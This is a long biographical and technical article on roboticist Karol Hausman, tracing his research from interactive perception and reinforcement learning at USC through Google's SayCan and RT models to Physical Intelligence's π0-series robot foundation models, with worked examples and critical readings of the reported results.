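# Karol Hausman: from robotics doctorate at USC to chief executive of Physical Intelligence

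## Education and doctoral research, 2012 to 2018

Karol Hausman is a Polish robotics researcher and the chief executive of Physical Intelligence, which he co-founded in 2024. The company builds robot foundation models, which are large models trained on many tasks and many robots and intended to serve as the starting point for any new use. During his career, robotics researchers moved from separate hand-built programs for seeing, planning and moving to single neural networks trained on data, and he has done research using both approaches.

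Hausman earned an MEng from Warsaw University of Technology in 2012, an MS from the Technical University of Munich in 2013 and a PhD in computer science from the University of Southern California (USC) in 2018, according to his Google Research profile. The profile also lists internships at Bosch (2013 and 2014), NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (2015), Qualcomm Research (2016) and Google DeepMind (2017). The USC Digital Library lists a dissertation, *Rethinking perception-action loops via interactive perception and learned representations*, without an author beside the title. It is very probably Hausman's, because the title exactly describes the two halves of his doctoral work. His adviser was very probably Gaurav Sukhatme, a USC roboticist who co-wrote nearly everything Hausman published there.

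### Policies and pipelines

A policy is the rule that turns what a robot senses into its next action. Mathematically, it is a probability distribution $p(u_t \mid x_t)$, which gives the probability of each action $u_t$ in the state $x_t$ at time $t$ (where the arm is, where the cup is). Today the rule is usually a neural network, and there are two main ways to train one. In imitation learning, the policy copies recorded demonstrations, often made by teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries actions, and a reward (or a cost, which is a reward with the sign flipped) measures how well each attempt went. Reinforcement learning needs no teacher, but attempts on a real robot are slow and expensive.

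For most of the history of robotics, engineers split the job into stages instead of using a single policy of this kind, as Hausman recounts in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, an interview with him and a colleague. When a robot picks up a glass, a perception program locates the glass, a planner computes a path for the arm, and a controller drives the motors along the path. Each stage relies on the output of the one before it. If perception puts the glass three centimetres too far left, the path will lead to the wrong place even if the planner makes no mistake.

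*Redefining the Perception-Action Interface*, a work from Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, reports that the pipeline tends to fail when part of the scene is out of view, or when objects are transparent or change shape. It also reports that the alternative, policies that go directly from raw sensor data to actions, does badly in unfamiliar arrangements. Hausman began his research by trying to repair the pipeline, though he now argues strongly for the direct approach.

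### Pulling on a door to find the hinge

The solution was interactive perception, in which a robot pushes, pulls or otherwise touches things to perceive them better. For example, it can be hard to tell from a photograph whether a closed cabinet door swings on a hinge, slides, or is locked. A robot can find out much of this by pulling on the door.

In *Active Articulation Model Estimation through Interactive Perception* (2015), Hausman, Niekum and colleagues described a program that used a tug on an object to calculate how its parts were joined. The program considered four possibilities: two parts could be fixed together (rigid), slide along a straight line like a drawer (prismatic), turn around an axis like a door (rotational), or have no joint between them (free-body). It tracked 500 candidate explanations at once, using a technique called a particle filter. Each candidate specified a joint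 type and its measurements, such as the position of the hinge and the radius of the swing, and was weighted by how well it fitted the evidence.

A camera tracked the moving part, and candidates that predicted its positions well gained weight. The robot then gripped the part and tried to move it about ten centimetres in some direction, and whether it moved served as further evidence. The probability of movement is 0 for a rigid joint and 1 for a free body. For the other two it is $e^{-\gamma\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the angle between the pull and the motion that the candidate predicts, and $\gamma$ is a constant that depends on the stiffness of the arm. A drawer, for example, should move when pulled straight out but not when pulled sideways.

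In an example with illustrative numbers, a short look at the door leaves the robot with a 40% chance that it is hinged, 40% that it slides outwards and 20% that it is free. The robot tugs sideways, in the plane of the door. A free panel would certainly move, while a hinged or sliding one would move with probability 0.1. The door stays put, which rules out the free panel. Next the robot needs a pull whose chance of success differs between the two remaining explanations, because it would learn nothing from one that succeeds half the time under both. It uses a pull that succeeds with probability 0.8 if the door is hinged and 0.2 if it slides. The door moves, and moves again on a second pull with the same odds.

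| Illustrative example | Hinged | Sliding | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any contact | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Sideways tug, door stays put | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Outward pull, door moves | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Second outward pull, door moves | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0 |

How should the robot pick its pulls? The obvious rule is to choose the one that should leave the least uncertainty afterwards. Hausman and colleagues tried this on a cabinet door and found it almost as slow as pulling at random. What worked much better was to choose the pull that should change the weights most, in whatever direction. (They measured the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.)

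A hinge has more unknown parameters than a slide, so shifting probability from "slide" to "hinge" temporarily increases overall uncertainty, even when the joint is a hinge. A rule that considers only how to reduce uncertainty at the next step therefore never makes that shift.

The comparison was small, with one door and five runs of seven pulls for each rule. The team also simulated the outcomes of the pulls, counting any pull within 30 degrees of the true direction as a success, so that a slipping gripper would not affect the results.

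Using the better rule, the researchers ran the whole system on a PR2, a two-armed research robot on wheels. The robot needed two actions to identify the right joint type for the cabinet door and three for a locked drawer. In the most telling case, a person slid one whiteboard eraser past another in a straight line. This motion looks exactly like a drawer opening, and a program that only watched would almost certainly have classified it as one. The robot pushed the eraser at right angles to that line and the eraser moved, which ruled out the drawer explanation after one action.

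These results relied on several aids. The camera located the objects by printed markers, the grip point was known in advance, and in most trials a human demonstration supplied the first set of candidates. The need for a good starting estimate has persisted. According to *Online Estimation and Manipulation of Articulated Objects* (2026), earlier interactive methods all need a known grasp point and a good initial guess about the joint; its own system uses a learned prediction and then corrects the estimate while the robot opens the object. *Query-Conditioned Articulation Estimation from a Single Image* (2026) predicts plausible joints from one picture, before any contact. Hausman's team had named previously learned priors as a next step in 2015, so the later work looks more like a continuation of the idea than a refutation.

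### The turn to deep learning

In The Generalist's podcast interview *Why Robots Still Struggle With Simple Tasks* (2026), Hausman says a lecture by Sergey Levine convinced him to abandon the direction of his PhD and move fully to deep learning. Levine, a roboticist at Berkeley and later a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, was training neural networks to control robots from camera images.

The lecture probably took place in 2015 or 2016. On Hausman's own publication list, the papers up to 2015 are about interactive perception, touch sensing and flying robots. The first paper with "reinforcement learning" in its title, about a robot adjusting its grip on an object, is from 2016, and the first he wrote with Levine is from 2017. The change seems to have been less abrupt than the anecdote suggests, since he kept publishing papers on drone navigation and calibration until he graduated.

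The paper with Levine addresses how many attempts a robot needs to learn by trial and error. Reinforcement learning methods were of two broad kinds. Model-based methods use a few attempts to fit an approximate model of how the robot and its surroundings respond, then compute a better policy from it, but they go wrong where the model is inaccurate. Model-free methods shift the policy directly towards the attempts that turned out well, and can handle almost any task given enough attempts.

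The difference causes problems when objects make contact. A stick swung at a puck either hits it or misses, and a smooth model fits that abrupt change poorly.

Chebotar, Hausman and colleagues (2017), in *Combining Model-Based and Model-Free Updates for Trajectory-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, used both kinds in sequence. Their basic policy was very simple. At each of 100 time steps, the action is a linear function of the state plus some noise, $u_t = K_t x_t + k_t + \text{noise}$, with separate numbers $K_t$ and $k_t$ for every step. One round of learning went like this:

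1. Run the current policy ten times on the robot.
2. Fit a linear model of the motion and a quadratic approximation $\hat{c}$ of the true cost $c$.
3. Improve the policy against $\hat{c}$, without straying far from the old one. This is the model-based step.
4. Work out what the approximation missed, $\tilde{c} = c - \hat{c}$, and reweight the attempts by $\exp(-\tilde{S}/\eta)$, where $\tilde{S}$ adds up the missed cost over the rest of the attempt and $\eta$ sets how sharply to favour the good ones. This is the model-free step.

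The algorithm takes a smaller model-based step when the model fails to capture a large share of the total cost. It therefore uses the model for the easy part, bringing the arm to the puck, and trial and error for the hit.

The team tested the combination of model-free and model-based methods on a PR2 robot with two tasks, starting from random policies and with no demonstrations. In the first, the robot had to knock a puck into a goal 1.4 metres away. The model-free method alone never touched the puck, the model-based method alone occasionally hit it in various directions, and the combination scored consistently. In the second, the robot had to push a power plug into a socket. The model-free method did not reach the socket, the model-based method succeeded 60% of the time, and the combination succeeded on every attempt once training had settled. Each skill took 200 to 250 attempts to learn,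 which was less than an hour of robot time.

The researchers then used an existing technique, guided policy search, to train a neural network to copy several of these simple controllers, each good at one version of the task. The network put the puck in the goal in 90% of 30 shots spread over three goal positions, one of which was not used in training.

The robot got the puck's position from a motion-capture system rather than learning from what it saw, and the method required the scene to be reset to the same starting state before each attempt. The robot also learned each task from scratch, so practicing hockey did not help it with the plug.

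### One network, many skills

Hausman worked on that last problem during an internship at DeepMind, according to a footnote in *Learning Skill Embeddings for Transferable Robot Skills* (2017), a workshop paper he wrote with Springenberg and colleagues. The full paper appeared in 2018 at ICLR, a machine learning conference, as *Learning an Embedding Space for Transferable Robot Skills*.

The idea is to give the policy an extra input, a short list of numbers $z$ that works as a code for a skill. The same network facing the same scene pushes a block under one code and lifts it under another. Nobody assigns the codes by hand. Three networks learn together:

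- an embedding network takes the label of a task and produces a distribution over codes for it;
- the policy takes the current state and a code, and produces an action;
- an inference network looks at a stretch of the resulting behaviour and tries to recover the code behind it.

The third network may look superfluous, but without it nothing stops the policy from ignoring the code and doing much the same thing every time. The researchers therefore added its success to the reward:

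$$\hat{r} = r + \alpha_2 \log q(z \mid a, s^H) + \alpha_3 H[\pi(a \mid s, z)]$$

Here $r$ is the ordinary reward for the task. The second term is higher when the inference network $q$ can identify the code from the action $a$ and the recent states $s^H$, and the third is higher when the actions under any one code are more varied. A further term rewards a wide spread of codes for each task. The weights $\alpha$ set how much each of these terms counts.

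For a new task, the policy stays frozen and a new network learns only which code to feed it at each moment. The robot therefore searches among movements it can already make instead of starting again from raw motor commands.

The researchers used two toy experiments to check that the codes behaved as intended. In the first, a moving point earned the same reward at any of four goals. Most methods find only one goal in this setting. The new method found all four when the codes were made of on-off values, but only two when they were drawn from a bell curve. In the second experiment, the researchers gave the system four task labels but made two of the tasks identical, and the embedding network learned nearly the same codes for both.

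The harder tests used a simulated robot arm. In one, called L-wall, the arm had practised pushing a block to a goal and lifting a block, and now had to bring the block to a goal behind an L-shaped wall. Learning from scratch failed, as did using the codes without the inference network. The full method succeeded because many of its ways of lifting the block happened to involve scooping it up against the side of the container, and the same sideways pressure was needed to slide the block around the wall.

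Another test, in which the arm had to pull a block around a short wall while a spring dragged it back, showed less of an advantage for the full method. It learned faster at first, but the version without the inference network eventually did about as well. Variety seems to help when the new task requires something the old ones didn't directly require, and to matter much less when a blend of two known skills is enough.

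All of this happened in simulation, and the policy received the block's exact position instead of a camera image. It also needed a lot of data. The training curves for the L-wall task run to about 3,000 episodes on each of 16 parallel workers, while the PR2 learned to play hockey in 200 to 250 attempts. Hausman was the last author of a 2018 follow-up at USC on transferring composable skills of this sort from simulation to real robots.

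Jost Tobias Springenberg, the second author of the DeepMind paper, later joined Physical Intelligence and appears with Hausman in the Sequoia Capital interview. Hausman worked as a research assistant at USC until May 2018, according to his staff directory entry on The Org, *Karol Hausman*, and he started at Google Brain the following month.

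## Google and Stanford, 2018 to early 2024

Hausman started at Google Brain as a research scientist. In 2023 Google merged Brain with DeepMind to form Google DeepMind, where he was a staff research scientist when he left to start Physical Intelligence. He was also an adjunct professor at Stanford, where he co-taught CS 224R, a course on deep reinforcement learning.

On his Google Research profile, Hausman described his aim as enabling robots to acquire general-purpose skills "autonomously" and "with minimal supervision". A later, nearly identical sentence on his own page leaves out those phrases. His teams' research changed in a similar way, from letting fleets of robots practise by themselves to relying on large collections of human demonstrations and on models trained on the web.

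### Seven arms and twelve tasks

Google's earlier reinforcement learning system, QT-Opt, needed more than 500,000 attempts to learn to grasp objects from a bin. A household robot would need hundreds of skills, and training each one separately with that many attempts was infeasible.

In *MT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Varley and colleagues (2021) spread the effort of collecting data by training one network on twelve tasks at once. Seven robot arms made nearly 800,000 attempts over 16 months, mostly at picking up plastic food and putting it on a plate. A motorised hinge tipped the objects back into their bin between attempts, so nobody had to reset the scene by hand, as in Hausman's doctoral experiments.

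The network estimates a quantity called the Q-value, $Q(s, a, \mathcal{T})$. This is the chance that task $\mathcal{T}$ will end in success if the robot, with image $s$ in its camera, makes movement $a$ and acts well afterwards. To choose a movement, the program scores a batch of random candidates, draws a new batch close to the best ones, and carries out the winner. Since only the end of an attempt reveals whether it worked, training has to pass the result backwards. It pulls each estimate towards

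$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a', \mathcal{T})$$

where $r$ is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, $s'$ is the next image, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. If the estimate is high once the gripper holds a carrot, the movement that closed the gripper inherits most of that value.

A single attempt can provide training data for several tasks. If an arm practising "lift anything" picks up a carrot, the attempt counts as a success at lifting the carrot and a failure at lifting the banana. A second network, trained on about 5,000 human-labelled images per task, judged these outcomes from the final images. The researchers shared attempts only between similar tasks, because sharing them among all twelve gave each task too many irrelevant failures. They also drew equally from every task during training, so that 635,000 attempts at lifting anything would not outweigh 6,000 at lifting a can.

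The finished system lifted any object 89% of the time and averaged 58% over the twelve tasks. It lifted a can 43% of the time, against 1% for a network trained only on attempts at that task. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the balancing. The average was 32% without balancing or sharing, 55% with balancing alone, and 58% with both. Sharing helped more on the six tasks with the least data, raising success from 42% to 50%.

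The system also needed less practice to learn new tasks. The team added two, lifting a cloth and covering an object with it. After less than a day of practice, the system succeeded in 70% and 44% of attempts, respectively, compared with 33% and 5% for a network trained on those two tasks alone.

Still, after 16 months of practice, the robot lifted a plastic box 29% of the time. Each new task required another set of labelled images, and users could only pick tasks from a numbered list.

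### Sorting office waste

In *Deep RL at Scale*, Herzog, Rao and colleagues (2023) used an improved version of the method outside the laboratory. In three office buildings, 23 wheeled robots from Everyday Robots, a sister company of Google, moved misplaced rubbish between recycling, compost and landfill bins. The training data comprised 9,527 robot hours gathered over 24 months.

A robot that started with random movements would almost never sort anything, so the team worked up to the full job. The first successes came from a hand-written program that grasped an object about 20% of the time and from a simulator whose images a neural network had altered to look real. The robots then practised 15 tasks of rising difficulty, from grasping anything to complete sorting. After each week of practice, the team retrained the policy on all the data and sent it back to the fleet.

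To protect the robots and their surroundings, the program limited the arm to a box-shaped space over the bins. It also cut movements short before a predicted collision and stopped all motion when the force at the wrist exceeded 7 newtons, roughly the weight of a 700-gram object.

In tests on recreated office scenes, the robots sorted 84% of the misplaced objects. The figure was 67% with training in simulation only, and 59% without a separate vision model that marked each misplaced object with a coloured dot indicating the correct bin. The researchers call their method end-to-end learning, meaning that one network goes from camera images to actions. The network did receive the raw image, but it also depended on a separately trained perception stage, much like the older pipelines.

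Results in the offices were lower. The team weighed the misplaced waste before and after the robots' visits and found reductions of 53%, 52% and 39% in three deployments. The "up to 53%" in the paper's introduction comes from only 15 visits to waste stations. The 39% comes from 277 visits, when more people had returned to the offices after the pandemic, and is probably the best guide to how the system would do in normal use.

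The offices were also a poor source of training data, because robots had to wait for people to throw things away. They supplied 32,500 attempts in 14 months. The "robot classrooms", where 20 robots practised on rubbish that staff had set out, supplied 540,000 in four months, roughly sixty times as many per month. All of these attempts were at a single task, sorting rubbish.

### SayCan

While the waste robots were still at work, Hausman and others at Google tried using a language model to decide which skills a robot should use and in what order. They called the system SayCan (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022, *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*).

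A language model has read a great deal about cleaning up spills, but it has no information about the room. Asked for help with a spilled drink, it may propose a vacuum cleaner where there is none. SayCan therefore doesn't let the model write its own answer. The robot has a list of skills with short descriptions, such as "pick up the sponge", and the language model only scores how likely each description is as the next step. The program multiplies that score by the estimated chance that the skill will succeed now:

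$$\text{score}(\pi) = p(\ell_\pi \mid i) \times p(c_\pi \mid s, \ell_\pi)$$

Here $i$ is the user's instruction, $\ell_\pi$ is the description of skill $\pi$, $s$ is the current situation, and $c_\pi$ means the skill is completed. The second factor comes from networks trained with MT-Opt's method. Because the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, their value estimates can serve as probabilities.

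Suppose someone says "I spilled my drink, can you help?" and no sponge is in view. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Skill | Language model's score | Chance of success now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Go to the table | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |
| Pick up the apple | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.008 |

The robot would try to pick up a sponge that isn't there if it used only the language model's scores, and would go to the table if it used only the success estimates. Multiplying the two gives "find a sponge" the highest score. Once the robot has found one, the program adds that step to the text and scores everything again. Picking up the sponge now has a good chance of success, say 0.85, and gets the highest score. The cycle ends when "done" scores highest.

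Multiplying makes sense if a skill that fails contributes nothing to the goal. The rule works poorly when a skill fails despite a high estimate, because the next round of scoring treats the step as done.

The team tested SayCan on 101 instructions, and three people judged each result. In a mock kitchen where the robots had trained, SayCan chose a correct plan for 84% of the instructions and carried it out for 74%. In a real office kitchen, the rates were 81% and 60%. Without the second factor, the rate of correct plans in the mock kitchen fell to 67%.

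Replacing the language model, PaLM, with a weaker one called FLAN cut successful executions from 74% to 61%, so progress in language models could improve a robot without any new robot data. For 21 requests involving drawers, every plan was correct, but the robot completed only 33% of them. Ahn and colleagues concluded that the main bottleneck was the range and quality of the robot's skills.

### RT-1 and actions as tokens

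SayCan's language model never controlled the arm. The next step was to build the controller itself like a language model.

Language models divide text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and most use a network design called the transformer to predict the next one. A robot's movements are continuous quantities, so *RT-1* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2022) divides the range of each one into 256 equal bins. For example, if the gripper could move up to 10 centimetres left or right in one step, each bin would be about 0.8 millimetres wide, and a movement of 3 centimetres to the right would fall into bin 166. RT-1 does this for seven quantities for the arm and gripper and three for the wheeled base. An eleventh output determines whether the robot moves its arm, moves its base or stops.

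The transformer takes the instruction and the last six camera images, compressed to 48 tokens, and outputs a probability for every bin. Training raises the probability of the bins that match a human demonstrator's actions. If half the demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the model can give high probability to bins on both sides. A model that predicted a single number instead could average their movements and steer straight into the obstacle.

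The training was pure imitation learning. People recorded about 130,000 demonstrations on 13 robots over 17 months, covering 744 instructions such as "place water bottle upright". The team also trained two earlier designs, Gato and BC-Z, on the same data for comparison.

| Success rate (%) | Familiar instructions | New instructions | Distracting objects | New backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 97 | 76 | 83 | 59 |
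| Gato | 65 | 52 | 43 | 35 |
| BC-Z | 72 | 19 | 47 | 41 |

"New" here means new combinations of familiar actions and objects. If the team held back "pick up the apple" from training, the robot had still practised picking up other things and had handled apples in other ways. Brohan and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that a policy trained to imitate may never outperform its demonstrators.

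Variety in the data mattered more than volume. Removing a quarter of the tasks, which held only 3% of the demonstrations, hurt generalisation (performance outside the training data) about as much as removing half the demonstrations.

### RT-2 and knowledge from the web

RT-1 was trained only on data from its 13 robots. Collecting robot data on the scale of the web was not realistic, so *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) started from two vision-language models that had already been trained on web data. Vision-language models take images and questions as input and answer in text. Hausman was a co-author on PaLM-E, one of the two models.

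The change was small. RT-2 writes an action as a line of text, such as "1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255". The first number encodes whether to end the attempt, the next six give the movement and rotation of the gripper, and the last sets how far to open it. The model produces these numbers the same way it produces words. Its training continued to include web tasks, such as answering questions about pictures, alongside RT-1's robot demonstrations. Brohan and colleagues named this type of system a vision-language-action model, or VLA.

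RT-2 did about as well as RT-1 on familiar tasks and succeeded about twice as often with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings. The best version did more than three times as well on instructions that relied on ideas absent from the robot data, such as "move apple to 3" or a request in Spanish. A version trained from scratch, without the web training, performed very poorly. Continuing the web tasks during robot training also helped, probably because the model retained more of its earlier training.

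In The Generalist's interview, Hausman discusses "the Taylor Swift demo" as an example of combining robots with language models. This was very probably an RT-2 demonstration in which the robot had to move a Coke can to a picture of the singer. The robot already had plenty of practice moving cans, but its ability to tell which picture was hers came from web data.

Throughout the study, web training helped the robot use its existing movements for new purposes but did not teach it new movements. A model that recognises a hammer in a photograph still cannot swing one if no demonstration contained a similar movement.

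RT-2's size was another drawback. The largest version had 55 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, compared with RT-1's 35 million. It ran on remote servers and issued only one to three commands per second. *Transfer Learning in Robotics*, a 2023 survey, described robotics transformers as not yet suitable for self-sufficient autonomous systems.

### Data from many kinds of robot

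If movement data has to come from robots, one way to get more is to pool data from many laboratories. But arms with different joints and cameras (different "embodiments") need different commands, so it was unclear whether pooling would help.

RT-1 had offered some evidence that it could. The team added to the training data 209,000 successful grasps that QT-Opt had collected on a different make of arm. The robot's success at picking objects from a bin rose from 22% to 39%, though nobody had demonstrated that task on it. Its success on other tasks fell by only two percentage points. Training on the other arm's data alone gave 0%, so that data helped only when combined with the robot's own.

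*Open X-Embodiment* (2023) extended this to more than a million recorded episodes from 22 robot embodiments. The collection combined 60 existing datasets and was released openly, along with models called RT-X. Hausman counts 34 institutions and more than 170 authors, but the figure in the paper's text is 21 institutions.

*AutoRT* (2024), a Google DeepMind project, was another attempt to get more data. Language models generated tasks for more than 20 robots, which gathered 77,000 episodes. The byline names only the company, and Hausman's publication list omits the paper, so there is little basis for crediting him with any of the work.

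### Hausman's share of the work

SayCan has 45 authors, RT-1 has 51 and RT-2 has 54, all listed alphabetically, so the common citation "Brohan et al." doesn't show what Anthony Brohan or Hausman contributed. The order can also change between versions. *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW* (2026) cites the conference version of RT-2 with the names almost exactly reversed, putting Brianna Zitkovich first instead of last.

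Contribution statements are more useful, though teams write their own. The clearest case is SayCan. According to its statement, Hausman co-led the project, developed the method, trained the robot's underlying policies and wrote the paper with others. Only four other people are listed as designing or implementing SayCan itself: Brian Ichter, Sergey Levine, Alexander Toshev and Fei Xia.

For RT-1, the statement lists Hausman under evaluations, infrastructure, leadership and writing, but not among the twelve people responsible for the network architecture. He therefore probably should not get credit for designing the transformer. On both papers he was one of three corresponding authors, the contacts for readers' questions.

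Author order is more informative on the reinforcement learning papers. Hausman is last author on *MT-Opt*, and a note marks him as an equal contributor with the first two authors. The last position in this field usually goes to a senior researcher who guided the work. On *Deep RL at Scale* he is one of five equal lead authors.

Hausman is listed as an author on RT-2 and Open X-Embodiment, but the author lists don't show what he contributed. His research interests are clearer in papers with fewer authors on which he is listed last. One of these, *Relay Policy Learning* (2019), has five authors and combines imitation with reinforcement learning for long tasks. In 2023 he gave an Early Career Keynote at the Conference on Robot Learning, where several of these papers appeared.

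## Founding and leading Physical Intelligence, 2024 to December 2026

Hausman and six others founded Physical Intelligence in San Francisco in 2024. Redpoint, an investor in the company, names the others in its profile *Physical Intelligence* as Adnan Esmail, Chelsea Finn, Lachy Groom, Brian Ichter, Sergey Levine and Quan Vuong. The conference organiser AI Engineer lists the same seven founders, with Hausman as chief executive. He still held the post in November 2026, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026), which mentions only four of the founders.

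Several of the founders already knew each other's work well. Levine and Finn had written *MT-Opt* with Hausman, and Ichter had helped design SayCan. Groom was a former executive at the payments company Stripe.

It is unclear why the group left Google. They planned to build a single model that could control any robot, betting that more data and larger models would improve robots as they had improved chatbots. According to The Generalist's summary of the company's thesis, this would work only if the founders resisted commercial pressure to specialise.

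Hausman speaks publicly about the research and the choice of business partners. His share of the technical work is hard to determine because all seven founders, including Groom, are authors on each of the four main model papers, and the author lists are alphabetical. The lists grew from 24 names in October 2024 to 87 in April 2026 as the research effort expanded.

### π0

The company names its models after π, the usual symbol for a policy. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) built the first, π0, on PaliGemma, an open vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. RT-2 was also built on models of this kind, but it wrote out its movements as text, which is too slow for delicate work such as folding cloth. π0 adds a network of 300 million parameters, the "action expert", which uses the larger network's internal results to produce 50 consecutive movements at once, enough for one second of motion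 at 50 commands per second.

The action expert uses flow matching, a technique also found in image generators. During training, the program mixes a demonstrated movement $A$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$A^\tau = \tau A + (1-\tau)\epsilon$$

$\tau$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the demonstrated movement). Given the mixture, the camera images and the instruction, the network learns to predict the direction from the noise to the movement, $A - \epsilon$. (The paper prints $\epsilon - A$, which doesn't fit its update rule and is probably a mistake.) To act, the robot starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted direction in ten steps.

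Suppose the gripper should move 3 centimetres to the right, and the random starting value is 1 centimetre to the left. The gap is 4 centimetres, so each of the ten steps adds 0.4 centimetres. When demonstrators took two routes around an obstacle, some starting values lead to one route and some to the other, so π0 can represent both without RT-1's bins.

The team trained π0 on more than 10,000 hours of robot data, combining its own data from 68 tasks and seven robot configurations with open datasets such as Open X-Embodiment. Laundry folding was over-represented, so the researchers weighted each combination of task and robot by $n^{0.43}$, where $n$ is its number of samples. A combination with 100 times as much data as another therefore counted only about seven times as much.

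Training had two stages. The first used varied demonstrations of mixed quality, including mistakes and recoveries. The second, fine-tuning, used a smaller and cleaner set of demonstrations for one task. The simplest tasks used 5 hours of data, and the hardest used 100 or more. A model trained only on clean demonstrations rarely encounters mistakes, so it doesn't learn how to recover from them.

After the first stage alone, π0 was nearly perfect at folding a flattened T-shirt and at an easy version of clearing a table. It did much better than OpenVLA and Octo, two earlier robot models that the team retrained on the same data. π0 had more training than those models, but it still did better when the researchers cut its training to a similar number of steps.

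The benefit of the first stage depended on how much data was available for the new task. When the task was putting a plastic container in a microwave, π0 clearly outperformed the other methods with one hour of demonstrations, but did only about as well as they did with five hours.

Each of these scores is an average over only ten attempts, and the company's own staff ran the tests, as they did for the three later papers. Physical Intelligence released π0's code and weights (the trained values of its parameters) on 4 February 2025, according to its list of releases, so outsiders can run the model on their own robots.

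### π0.5 in unfamiliar homes

π0 had mostly worked in settings similar to its training data. For the next model, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, wanted a two-armed robot on wheels to tidy homes it had never been in. They had about 400 hours of data from such robots, collected in about 100 homes. These made up only 2.4% of the examples in the first stage of training. The rest came from other robots, from web images with questions and captions, and from exercises in naming the next step of a chore.

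That last kind of exercise matters because π0.5 makes each decision in two parts. Told to clean the bedroom, it first writes a short instruction for itself, such as "pick up pillow", and then produces movements for that instruction:

$$\pi(a, \hat{\ell} \mid o, \ell) = \pi(a \mid o, \hat{\ell}) \, \pi(\hat{\ell} \mid o, \ell)$$

Here $\ell$ is the user's request, $\hat{\ell}$ the shorter instruction, $o$ what the robot senses, and $a$ its movements. SayCan made a similar split, but with a separate language model and a fixed list of skills. In π0.5, one network writes the instructions and produces the movements, and its instructions aren't limited to a fixed list. People helped train the network to write instructions by guiding the robot through chores with spoken-style commands instead of steering its arms.

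The first stage of training represents movements as tokens, because the model learns faster that way. RT-1's method would need 700 tokens for one second of a two-armed robot's motion (14 quantities at each of 50 moments). The company had therefore developed a compressor called FAST, which applies the transform used in JPEG images to the sequence of movements, then gives each common pattern a single token. The second stage adds an action expert like π0's, which is faster when the robot has to act.

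The team tested π0.5 in three real homes that were not in the training data. The robots put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, and the π0.5 paper describes them as consistently successful. The scores measure the share of steps completed, so moving half the dishes earns about 50%. The paper also describes robots cleaning a whole kitchen or bedroom for 10 to 15 minutes, but many of the measured tasks took 2 to 5 minutes.

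In a more controlled test in mock homes, the researchers varied the number of locations in the mobile-robot data from 3 to 104. Performance generally rose with the number of locations, and with 104 the model did about as well as a version trained on data from the test homes. This is good evidence that new rooms were no longer the main obstacle, at least for these chores.

The model performed much worse when trained without the data from other robots. Leaving out the web data made no significant difference to the chores, but the model did worse when users asked for kinds of object that were missing from the robot data. Web training had similarly helped RT-2 more with recognising things than with moving.

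### Learning from its own attempts

π0 and π0.5 learned by imitation, which gives a robot little chance to become faster or more reliable than the people it copies. With π∗0.6, the company returned to reinforcement learning, the subject of much of Hausman's earlier work. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, call their method RECAP.

The method relies on a value function, a second network that estimates how many steps remain until the task is done. The reward is −1 for every step, 0 for finishing and a large penalty for failing. If the robot is on course to finish in 1,000 steps, the value $V$ is therefore about −1,000. To judge a stretch of $N$ steps, the program compares the estimates before and after it:

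$$A = -N + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

This quantity is the advantage. For example, the value function might estimate that 1,000 steps remain in folding a shirt. Fifty steps later, the sleeve lies flat and the estimate is 900. The advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50, because the robot is 50 steps ahead of the original estimate. If the robot had dropped the sleeve and the estimate had risen to 1,100, the advantage would have been −150.

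The program then labels each movement in the training data "Advantage: positive" if it beats a threshold for that task and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The policy trains on both kinds, with the label as an extra input. Bad attempts remain useful because the policy learns to tell them apart from good ones. When the robot goes to work, the program always supplies the positive label to prompt the better kind of movement.

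During some attempts, an expert watched and took over by teleoperation when the robot went wrong. The program labelled all of these corrections positive, on the assumption that experts correct well. The corrections helped with large mistakes, such as getting into a position the robot couldn't recover from. But taking over interrupts the robot and does little to teach it speed, so finer improvements had to come from the robot's own attempts.

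The main measure was throughput, the number of successful completions per hour. A robot that takes three minutes per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time has a throughput of 18. If it takes two minutes and succeeds equally often, its throughput is 27.

Practice on the robot more than doubled throughput for making espresso and folding varied laundry, compared with the same model after training on demonstrations. It also roughly halved failures. The team tested varied laundry only on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items, and this was the one task where success stayed below about 90%.

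The robots needed far less practice than in *MT-Opt*, which used nearly 800,000 attempts. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts, with no human corrections, raised throughput by 50%. Assembling cardboard boxes took more practice, with 600 attempts without help and 360 with corrections in each round. Throughput fell after the first round but reached twice its starting level after the second.

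In another test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier policy often folded it wrongly. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time. This shows that practice can correct a specific mistake, though the test used one shirt and a fixed starting position.

The company also had the robot make espresso for 13 hours and fold laundry in a new home for more than two hours. The robot still needed people to judge its attempts, reset the scene and step in, which Amin and colleagues list as a limitation. *MT-Opt* had automated the judging and resetting, but for much simpler tasks.

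### Laundry and parcels

On 24 February 2026, Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts by two partner companies that were using its models in real businesses. Weave Robotics folds clothes at a laundromat in San Francisco, and Ultra packs online orders in its customers' warehouses. Both have remote staff who step in when a robot gets stuck.

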